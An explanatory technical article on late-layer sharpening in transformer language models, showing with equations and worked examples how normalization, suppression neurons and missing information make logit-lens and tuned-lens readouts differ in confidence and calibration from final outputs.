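# Late-Layer Sharpening in Language Models and How It Distorts Logit-Lens and Tuned-Lens Readouts

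## How a language model forms a prediction and how a lens reads it early

Late-layer sharpening is a proposed last step in how a language model predicts the next word. On this account, the final layers mostly make an existing prediction more definite, largely by making the alternatives less likely, and seldom produce a new one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often decode a model's internal state partway through and treat the result as the prediction so far. If the final layers then sharpen that prediction, the decoded version can have the same top word as the final output but quite a different confidence.

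### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that appears in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it on that task, and the training score depends only on the model's final output probabilities.

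A language model has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position (1,600 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2). An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector, and a stack of layers (48 in that model) then changes it. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can include information from its beginning. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the current vector and multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by that number. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

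Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for what that layer adds:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The attention part of $F_\ell$ also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. The residual stream is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, so whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. A late clean-up stage could consist partly of such cancellation.

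After the last layer, $L$, three operations turn the vector into probabilities. The final norm comes first. In its LayerNorm version it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Either way the overall length of the vector drops out. Next comes the unembedding, $W_U$, a matrix that turns the normalized vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Last, the softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so that they become positive and add up to one:

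$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability is the model's confidence in its top token.

The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum if the norm's scaling factor is held fixed. Ferrando and colleagues write this sum with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. Researchers can use it to measure how much a particular layer, or a single neuron, directly raises or lowers a particular token's score.

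### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Every $h_\ell$ has the same number of entries as $h_L$, so nothing prevents anyone from putting an earlier one through the final norm and the unembedding. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), did this with GPT-2 and named the technique the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

The softmax of these logits is the readout at layer $\ell$. The formula is still in current use: *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), a paper on fake-news detection, applies it at every layer and points out that at the top layer it reproduces the model's true logits. (The plots in the 2020 post differ in a detail. They use the vector after normalization but before the learned scale and shift.)

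In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text breaks off at "We train GPT-3, an aut". Early readouts continue it with "oreceptor", and later ones with "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". In GPT-2, the readouts usually start as nonsense in some of the earliest layers, then become words of roughly the right kind, and then a good guess that the remaining layers refine.

The logit lens could fail even if a network preserved all its information. As nostalgebraist observes, a network could perform exactly the same computation but rotate its vector at every layer, and the lens would then produce meaningless output. Two features of ordinary models make this less likely. Layers add to the stream, which makes it easy for training to leave most of the vector unchanged. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies,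 and the directions that encode a given piece of information do shift somewhat from layer to layer, which researchers call representation drift.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a correction for it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The lens has a separate square matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer. Training adjusts each pair so that the readout matches the model's final-layer distribution as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. The matrix can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector can account for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, describes the result as the best prediction that can be made from the intermediate vector.

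A tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, and the true next token plays no part in the training. If a model is overconfident on some class of questions, a perfectly trained tuned lens would be just as overconfident on them.

### Entropy, KL divergence and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.47 bits. Papers often use low entropy as a stand-in for high confidence. The two usually go together, but two distributions with the same top probability can have different entropies. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have 1.5 bits.

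Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. With the final output as $p$ and a readout as $q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Researchers usually measure the gap between a readout and the model's final output with the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the final output gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the readout gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.33 bits. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, and swapping them in this example gives 0.45 bits. Belrose and colleagues put the final output first, both when training the tuned lens and when measuring a lens's bias toward particular tokens.

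Calibration brings in the outside world. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a network as perfectly calibrated when its confidence equals its probability of being correct: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. Real confidences take a continuous range of values, so nobody can check this exactly from a finite sample. The standard workaround is to sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

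$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy differs from confidence by 0.1 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$.

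A predictor can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. If someone guesses at random among four answers, always with confidence 0.25, and is right a quarter of the time, their ECE is zero. An early readout could likewise have a low ECE while usually being wrong, as long as its confidence is similarly low.

Measuring confidence with a lens also requires choosing which tokens to count. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, where the next token should be an answer letter and it is clear which letter is correct. But a lens produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, whose prompts offer the letters A and B, reports both the probability of the top token overall and the probability of the top letter after rescaling A and B to sum to 1. In the middle layers, the top token overall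 is often an ordinary word, so the full-vocabulary figure often doesn't measure confidence in either answer.

### Three comparisons that are easy to merge

| Question about a readout | What it is compared with | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the same token? | The final output's top token | Share of predictions that agree |
| Is it as confident? | The final output's confidence | Difference in top probability or in entropy |
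| Does its confidence match its accuracy? | The correct answers | ECE |

Suppose that on 100 questions the readout and the final output always name the same token, the readout with confidence 0.6 and the final output with 0.9. Which of them is calibrated depends on how many answers are right, which can't be determined from either distribution. If 60 are right, the readout has an ECE of zero and the final output is overconfident by 0.3. If 90 are right, the final output is calibrated and the readout is underconfident by 0.3. If 75 are right, both are off by 0.15. A gap between the readout's confidence and the final output's therefore doesn't show that the readout is miscalibrated, and closing the gap may make its calibration better or worse.

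KL divergence depends on every difference between two distributions at once, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. It also can't replace a check on the top token. If the final output splits 0.51 to 0.49 between two tokens and the readout splits them 0.49 to 0.51, the top token has changed, but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits.

The word "calibrated" can cause confusion because it may describe how closely a readout matches the model's final output or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When nostalgebraist writes that mid-network probabilities may not be perfectly calibrated, the passage is about how earlier layers rank the model's own final guess, not the true next token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, warns that logit-lens readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because training never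 prepares intermediate vectors for the final unembedding. That is a good reason to expect the readouts to differ from the final output, but testing whether their confidence matches their accuracy requires labeled answers. Joshi and colleagues have such answers, so they can track accuracy and ECE separately across layers.

### What an early readout leaves out

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inference has four stages and names the last one "residual sharpening". In the first stage, detokenization, early layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names. Feature engineering then builds up information about meaning and context, prediction ensembling converts it into candidate next tokens, and residual sharpening removes leftover features that add noise to the prediction. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and notes that the boundaries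 are approximate, that a single layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may differ from the average pattern.

For anyone using a lens, the difficulty comes from the layers after the one it decodes. Belrose and colleagues write the model's real logits in terms of an intermediate vector, which in the notation above gives

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Bigl(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Bigr)$$

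The logit lens is this formula with the sum set to zero, so it omits everything that layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ would add, whether that would change the answer or only sharpen it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose that rank in later layers. The tuned lens restores only the part of the sum that a fixed affine function of $h_\ell$ can predict. Later attention may bring in information from other positions that isn't yet in $h_\ell$, and no map applied to $h_\ell$ alone can recover it.

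## What sharpening does to an early readout, in equations

The logit lens leaves out whatever the remaining layers add to the residual stream. Call that sum

$$\Delta_\ell = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}) = h_L - h_\ell$$

The final logits are then $W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell + \Delta_\ell)$. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes omitting $\Delta_\ell$ as treating all the layers between $\ell$ and the output as the identity, which returns its input unchanged.

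Because the norm divides by the length of the whole vector, leaving out $\Delta_\ell$ has two effects on the logits. In a model with RMSNorm,

$$\text{Norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\;\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\lVert x\rVert$ is its length, $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Write $G$ for the unembedding with $\gamma$ folded in, so that $Gx = W_U(\gamma \odot x)$. Substituting into both sets of logits gives

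$$z_{\text{final}} = c\,z_{\text{lens}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h_L\rVert}\,G\Delta_\ell, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_L\rVert}$$

So the later layers multiply every logit in the readout by a common factor, $c$, and add a token-specific amount to each. This identity holds for any model weights, but the sizes of the two effects in a real model have to be measured. The equation also holds for LayerNorm if we first subtract the mean from each vector and set aside the fixed amount that the norm's learned shift adds to every readout, since $c$ doesn't multiply that amount.

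### Four causes of a gap

Representation drift is one cause of distorted early readouts. Suppose the evidence for a token at layer $\ell$ is 3 units along one axis, but the unembedding takes that token's logit from a second axis. Later layers move the 3 units to the second axis. The prediction hasn't changed, but the logit lens at layer $\ell$ gives the token a logit of 0. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) cites this kind of mismatch as the reason direct decoding can be unreliable.

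When only the scale changes, the later layers multiply the length of the vector by a factor $c$ and may add the same constant to every logit. That constant doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so only $c$ has any effect.

The readout misses suppression when $G\Delta_\ell$ is strongly negative for particular tokens, because it still gives those tokens the probability they had before suppression. The suppressed tokens can be correct answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the characters in a word, uses the logit lens to find where a model suppresses the correct count.

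Finally, an early readout uses only $h_\ell$, but $\Delta_\ell$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, so two texts could have the same $h_\ell$ and still end in different predictions.

These causes can occur together. A single neuron may both lower one token's logit and lengthen the vector, and so contribute to both terms of the equation.

### The final norm makes confidence depend on direction

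*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm, before the learned scale, as a radial projection that moves each vector straight toward or away from the origin onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. LayerNorm removes the vector's mean and then does the same. Doubling a vector therefore doesn't change its logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the unembedding stretches and rotates this sphere, so all the logit vectors a model can produce lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. This gives the logits a maximum size in any direction. A longer residual-stream vector doesn't raise that maximum, so the later layers can change the model's confidence only by changing the vector's direction.

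Parts of a hidden state that the unembedding ignores can shrink the logits without changing the ranking of any token. Suppose a vector has 3 units in a direction that affects the logits and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding ignores. Its length is 5, so after normalization the useful part is 3/5, or 0.6, of what it would be without the ignored part. The logits shrink by the same factor, so (5, 3, 0) becomes (3, 1.8, 0).

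If a later layer then removes the 4 units and does nothing else, the useful part is still 3 units long, but it is now the entire vector, and the logits become (5, 3, 0). The top token's probability rises from 0.74 to 0.88, and the order of the three tokens doesn't change. In the equation, $c$ is 5/3 and the second term is zero.

If a later layer instead adds the 4 ignored units, the readout is more confident than the final output, with a probability of 0.88 compared with 0.74. The algebra therefore doesn't require late layers to sharpen a prediction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that real models have directions the unembedding almost ignores, and that entropy neurons write to these directions to change the norm.

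The scale-free property is not quite exact, because real norms add a small constant $\epsilon$ inside the square root to prevent division by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) writes the result as a unit vector divided by $\sqrt{1 + d\epsilon/\lVert x\rVert^2}$, where $x$ is the vector after its mean is subtracted. With $\epsilon$ at 0.00001 and entries of typical size 1, the constant changes the result by about five parts in a million, and it would matter only for a very short vector.

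There is good evidence that the rescaling itself is large enough to matter. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed each attention head's output from the last residual-stream vector of GPT-2 Small and measured the effect on the correct token's logit. They compared this with the usual shortcut, which holds the norm's scaling factor fixed. The shortcut was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Holding the factor fixed lets researchers split logits into a sum with one term per component, but it can cause large errors for individual heads.

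Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the division in every norm, so that a vector's length affects the output. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and it became overconfident. This fits the idea that the norm helps regulate confidence, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the final rescaling isn't the only reason.

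### Telling a change of scale from suppression

If a later layer instead suppresses the runner-up in the original logits of (3, 1.8, 0) and leaves the norm's scaling factor unchanged, the logits become (3, 0, 0) and the top probability rises from 0.74 to 0.91. Removing the ignored part raised it to 0.88, so the two cases are hard to distinguish by the top token alone, but they differ in the probabilities of the other two tokens.

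The log-odds between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the total, so the log-odds is just the difference between the two logits:

$$\log\frac{p(i)}{p(j)} = z_i - z_j$$

A change of scale multiplies every one of these differences by $c$. Suppressing a token changes only the differences that involve it.

| | Logits | Top probability | Log-odds, leader to runner-up | Log-odds, leader to third | Log-odds, runner-up to third |
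|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early readout | (3, 1.8, 0) | 0.74 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Ignored part removed | (5, 3, 0) | 0.88 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Runner-up suppressed | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Leader raised by 0.9 | (3.9, 1.8, 0) | 0.88 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Removing the ignored part increases the runner-up's advantage over the third token from 1.8 to 3, even though both tokens lose probability to the leader. Suppressing the runner-up removes that advantage. Raising the leader does not change it, and gives the same top probability, to two decimals, as the change of scale.

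With a full vocabulary, a researcher could plot each token's final logit against its logit in the readout. Tokens whose logits were only rescaled lie on a straight line with slope $c$, and suppressed tokens fall below it. In an RMSNorm model, $c$ is the ratio of two vector lengths, so anyone with access to the model can measure it directly instead of estimating it from the plot.

The log-odds can't show whether a late layer promotes the leading token or suppresses all of its rivals equally. Raising the leader's logit by 0.9 gives exactly the same probabilities as lowering every other token's logit by 0.9, since the two sets of logits differ by a constant. No readout can distinguish the two cases, so the question has to be answered from the layer's weights.

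Drift can also look like a change of scale. In the example above, the 4 units might have been evidence for the prediction, encoded in a direction that the unembedding doesn't yet use. If the later layers move all 4 units into the useful direction, the vector has 7 useful units, whereas removing them would have left 3. After the norm, both vectors give (5, 3, 0). Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the 4 units vary with the predicted token.

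### What the best possible lens would show

A good enough function of $h_\ell$ could in principle correct drift, scale and suppression, provided that what the later layers do depends on $h_\ell$ alone. To see what remains when the lens is as good as possible, let $p$ be the final output in a given context and $q(h_\ell)$ the lens's readout, and choose the function $q$ that minimizes the expected KL divergence $\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q(h_\ell))]$. This is the tuned lens's training objective, except that here $q$ may be any function.

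Write $\bar p$ for the average final output over all contexts that share the same $h_\ell$:

$$\bar p(h_\ell) = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid h_\ell\,]$$

Expanding the logarithms and adding and subtracting $\log \bar p$ splits the objective in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\mid h_\ell\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\mid h_\ell\bigr] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

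The first term on the right doesn't depend on the lens. The second is zero when $q = \bar p$ and positive otherwise, so the ideal lens outputs $\bar p$, the average final distribution given $h_\ell$.

Results like this are standard in distillation, the training of one model to copy another. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) uses the same split to prove that the true conditional distribution minimizes expected cross-entropy. *Distillation of Discrete Diffusion by Exact Conditional Distribution Matching* (2025) gives a version for squared error, in which the best student outputs the teacher's average output given the student's input. A lens is a student whose input is $h_\ell$, so it has to average over everything else the final layer has access to.

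Averaging distributions tends to flatten them. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, and here the difference has an exact value:

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p)\mid h_\ell\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\mid h_\ell\bigr]$$

Suppose two equally common contexts have the same $h_\ell$, and later attention moves one to a final output of (0.9, 0.1) and the other to (0.1, 0.9). The ideal readout is (0.5, 0.5) for both. Its entropy is 1 bit, while each final output has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the lowest average KL divergence that any function of $h_\ell$ can achieve.

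Someone who decodes these contexts layer by layer would see the entropy drop from 1 bit to 0.47 late in the network, even though no layer has a separate sharpening role and the late layers only add information about which context it is. We would expect entropy to fall across layers under residual sharpening, but also if the model were still gathering information. Evidence for a separate sharpening stage therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the weights of the late layers or experiments that remove those layers.

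The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single context. If one context's final output is (0.5, 0.5) and an equally common context's is (0.7, 0.3), the ideal readout of both is (0.6, 0.4), which is more confident than the first context's final output.

Each token's average probability over the whole dataset is also the same under $\bar p$ as under $p$, so the ideal lens has no bias toward particular tokens, as Belrose and colleagues define bias. Missing information alone therefore can't explain the bias they measured in real logit lenses.

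If a lens can be any function of $h_\ell$, the theorem puts little restriction on it from layer 1 on. At layer 0 of GPT-2, the vector contains only the current token and its position, so many contexts share it exactly, and the ideal readout is the average of the model's predictions over those contexts. After the first attention layer, $h_\ell$ depends at least slightly on all the earlier tokens, so exact matches must be rare. A function of unlimited power could then work out the whole context from the small differences, run the rest of the model internally and output $p$ itself. The theorem becomes informative when the lens can use only a coarser summary of the vector. The same derivation holds with that summary in place of $h_\ell$, and "missing information" then means whatever is absent from the summary, including facts that are in the vector in a form the lens can't use.

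A related result needs no ties. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, consider a student network whose last step is a trainable matrix followed by a softmax, trained with the same order of KL divergence as the tuned lens. They prove that at any local optimum

$$\mathbb{E}[H(q)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the teacher, $q$ the student, and the averages run over the training contexts. The idea of the proof is to multiply the whole matrix by a number slightly above or below 1, which multiplies all the student's logits by that number. At an optimum this can't reduce the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average logit is the same whether one weights tokens by $q$ or by $p$, and from there the equation follows in a line. A student that can't fully match its teacher therefore ends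 up with higher entropy on average, by exactly the divergence left over.

### When a flatter readout is still calibrated

Suppose that the final output is exactly right, in that $p$ equals the true probability of each next token given the whole context. Averaging over the contexts that share $h_\ell$ then gives the true probability given $h_\ell$:

$$\bar p(v) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(v \mid \text{context}) \mid h_\ell\bigr] = \Pr(v \mid h_\ell)$$

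So the ideal readout is calibrated, like the final output, though it is less confident. In the example with two contexts, it gives the first token a probability of 0.5, and that token comes next half the time across the two contexts.

Forecasting researchers distinguish sharpness from calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, so unlike calibration, it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any strictly proper score, meaning one for which only the true probabilities give the best expected result, splits into three terms for the outcome's uncertainty, the forecast's resolution (how far it separates cases that turn out differently) and its reliability (how well its probabilities match frequencies).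 The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses a two-part version with a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases with different outcomes.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. In the example, it averages 0.47 bits for the final outputs and 1 bit for the readout. The extra 0.53 bits is all refinement loss, because the readout gives both contexts the same probabilities and its calibration loss is zero.

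The three questions about a readout have different answers when one context is more common than the other. If the context that ends at (0.9, 0.1) occurs three times as often as the one that ends at (0.1, 0.9), the ideal readout becomes (0.7, 0.3) in both. Its top token matches the final output's 75% of the time, and its confidence is 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the final output. Its top token is correct 70% of the time, which equals its confidence, so its ECE is zero.

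The assumption that the final output is exactly right is a strong one. If it fails, the ideal readout contains the average of the model's errors:

$$\bar p(v) - \Pr(v \mid h_\ell) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(v) - \Pr(v \mid \text{context}) \mid h_\ell\,\bigr]$$

In the earlier example, two equally common contexts have outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the final output is overconfident by 0.1 in each context. But the errors have opposite signs and cancel when the lens averages the two contexts, so its readout of (0.5, 0.5) is exactly right. If the model instead gave the same token 0.9 in both contexts and the true probability was 0.8 in both, the readout would be overconfident by the full 0.1. A perfectly trained lens therefore reproduces the model's overconfidence in full only when the model errs toward the same tokens across the contexts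 that the lens averages.

Zucchet and Linderman provide some evidence on whether real outputs come close to the assumption. Their theorem covers ordinary language-model training, with the text itself as the teacher, and predicts that a model's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy loss on its training data. In the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, they found a close match after pretraining, and also on the fine-tuning data after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models no longer matched on the pretraining data. A perfectly calibrated model must satisfy this equality, but a model whose errors cancel out can satisfy it too, so it is a weak test of calibration. It also doesn't test intermediate readouts.

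### What an affine map can absorb

The tuned lens can apply only an affine map, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, before decoding, so it is far more restricted than the ideal lens. How much distortion it can correct depends on what causes the distortion.

Drift is the easiest to correct. If the later layers only rotate or stretch the stream, in the same way for every input, $A_\ell$ can apply that same rotation or stretch and correct the drift completely. In the example with two axes, a matrix that swaps them gives the token its full logit.

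Suppression is harder to reproduce with an affine map, because neurons respond nonlinearly. The map can match a late layer that always lowers the same tokens by about the same amount, or one whose suppression grows in proportion to some feature of $h_\ell$, but it can't reproduce a threshold. Suppose a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a late neuron lowers a token's logit by 3 when the feature is 1 and does nothing otherwise. Ignoring the norm, a readout that uses the least-squares line lowers the logit by only 2.5 when the feature is 1, and it also lowers the logit by 1 when the feature is 0 and raises it by 0.5 when the feature is −1.

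Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the general form of this limit. Let $y$ be the final vector that the map should predict, and let $m(h) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h]$ be its average given the intermediate vector. In squared error, the best affine map is the closest affine function to $m$. The error of any affine map consequently splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - (Ah+b)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert y - m(h)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert m(h) - (Ah+b)\rVert^2$$

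The first part comes from information missing from $h$, so no function of $h$ can reduce it. The second comes from curvature in $m$, and a more flexible lens could reduce it. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence, so these formulas don't apply to it directly, but its loss splits similarly into the divergence of $p$ from $\bar p$ and the divergence of $\bar p$ from the readout. Yan and colleagues measured the nonlinear error in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, for a target that also includes the final vectors at later positions. The error shrank as the intermediate layer got closer to the last one. If that carries over to next-token readouts, curvature should be a smaller problem for late layers than for early ones.

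Multiplying $A_\ell$ by a number is a poor way to correct a change of scale, because the norm comes afterward and divides the number out. Doubling $A_\ell$ has no effect if $b_\ell$ is zero or is doubled too. Otherwise, it changes only the balance between $A_\ell h_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. For example, if $A_\ell h_\ell$ by itself would give logits of (5, 3, 0), and $b_\ell$ is a tenth as long and lies in a direction the unembedding ignores, doubling $A_\ell$ moves the top probability from 0.874 to 0.875. The effect can be larger if $b_\ell$ is long.

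The affine map can turn the vector. It can remove an ignored direction, which raises the logits in the earlier example from (3, 1.8, 0) to (5, 3, 0), or it can use $b_\ell$ to add length in that direction, which makes the readout flatter. Once the ignored part is gone, no affine map can enlarge the logits further while keeping their proportions. A fixed $b_\ell$ also flattens the readouts of short vectors more than those of long ones, which may not match the pattern that the later layers produce.

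Zucchet and Linderman's equation doesn't automatically apply to a tuned lens, because their proof requires a student that can scale all its logits freely, and the tuned lens has a frozen unembedding behind a norm. The lens's average entropy may be above or below the value in the equation. Training one extra number per layer, a temperature that multiplies the logits after the unembedding, would satisfy the condition. At an optimum, the lens's average entropy on its training data would then exceed the final output's by exactly the remaining KL divergence.

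## Evidence from the output weights of neurons

A model's weights offer evidence about whether there is a separate sharpening stage, which falling entropy in the readouts can't establish. An MLP neuron's output weights determine which tokens' scores it can directly raise or lower. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) reports many late neurons that each lower the scores of a small group of related tokens. These neurons become much more common at the very end of the network, where they would be expected if they contributed to residual sharpening. But a neuron that suppresses tokens doesn't always make a prediction sharper.

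### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is its vector of output weights. Multiplying $w_{\text{out}}$ by $G$, the unembedding with the norm's learned scale folded in, gives one number per vocabulary token:

$$e = G\,w_{\text{out}}$$

If the norm's scaling factor stays fixed, the neuron's direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is proportional to $a\,e_v$. Gurnee and colleagues summarize the distribution of these numbers with two statistics:

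$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_v-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_v-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $e_v$ over the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have effects far from all the others (a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3). Skew is positive if those few effects are above the mean and negative if they are below it. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

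One neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of integers between 1700 and 2050, most of which appear in text as years, and has little effect on other tokens. Another neuron lowers the probability of integers in the same range. In a simplified version of the first neuron, the effects on tokens' logits are bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 10 for 0.7% of tokens, or about 350 in GPT-2's vocabulary. These effects have a skew of 3.1 and a kurtosis of 26. Subtracting 10 from the same tokens instead changes the skew to −3.1 but does not change the kurtosis.

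The test can miss a weaker neuron. If the neuron adds 5 instead of 10, its kurtosis is only 6, below the cutoff of 10 that Gurnee and colleagues use when they compare the skews of neurons in the last layers. They also describe partition neurons, which split the vocabulary in two. For example, one raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. Such a neuron affects most tokens, so it stands out by the variance of its effects rather than by a few extreme values.

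Adding a constant to every $e_v$ changes neither statistic, so a neuron that lowers the logits of all tokens except years counts as a prediction neuron by this test. "Promotion" and "suppression" here mean raising and lowering the logits of a few tokens relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

### Where these neurons sit

Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on five GPT-2 Medium models that differ only in their random starting weights. Each has 24 layers and 98,304 MLP neurons. To compare layers, they replaced $e_v$ with the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{out}}$ and each token's unembedding vector, so that tokens with long vectors wouldn't dominate. In all five models, prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the layers. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly become much more common.

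GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which might have produced the pattern artificially. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same result. They interpret the pattern as a sign that the model first makes affirmative predictions, and that suppression neurons then sharpen the distribution or make it better calibrated.

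Lad and colleagues applied the same criteria to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint of the model, and their density peaks at roughly 85% of its depth (about layer 41 of 48 in the largest GPT-2). Their share then declines, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. Lad and colleagues use this pattern as part of their evidence for residual sharpening.

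The density of prediction and suppression neurons varies a lot between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues report that these densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. So each type probably makes up about 2% to 5% of a layer in GPT-2, and most of its late neurons are neither type.

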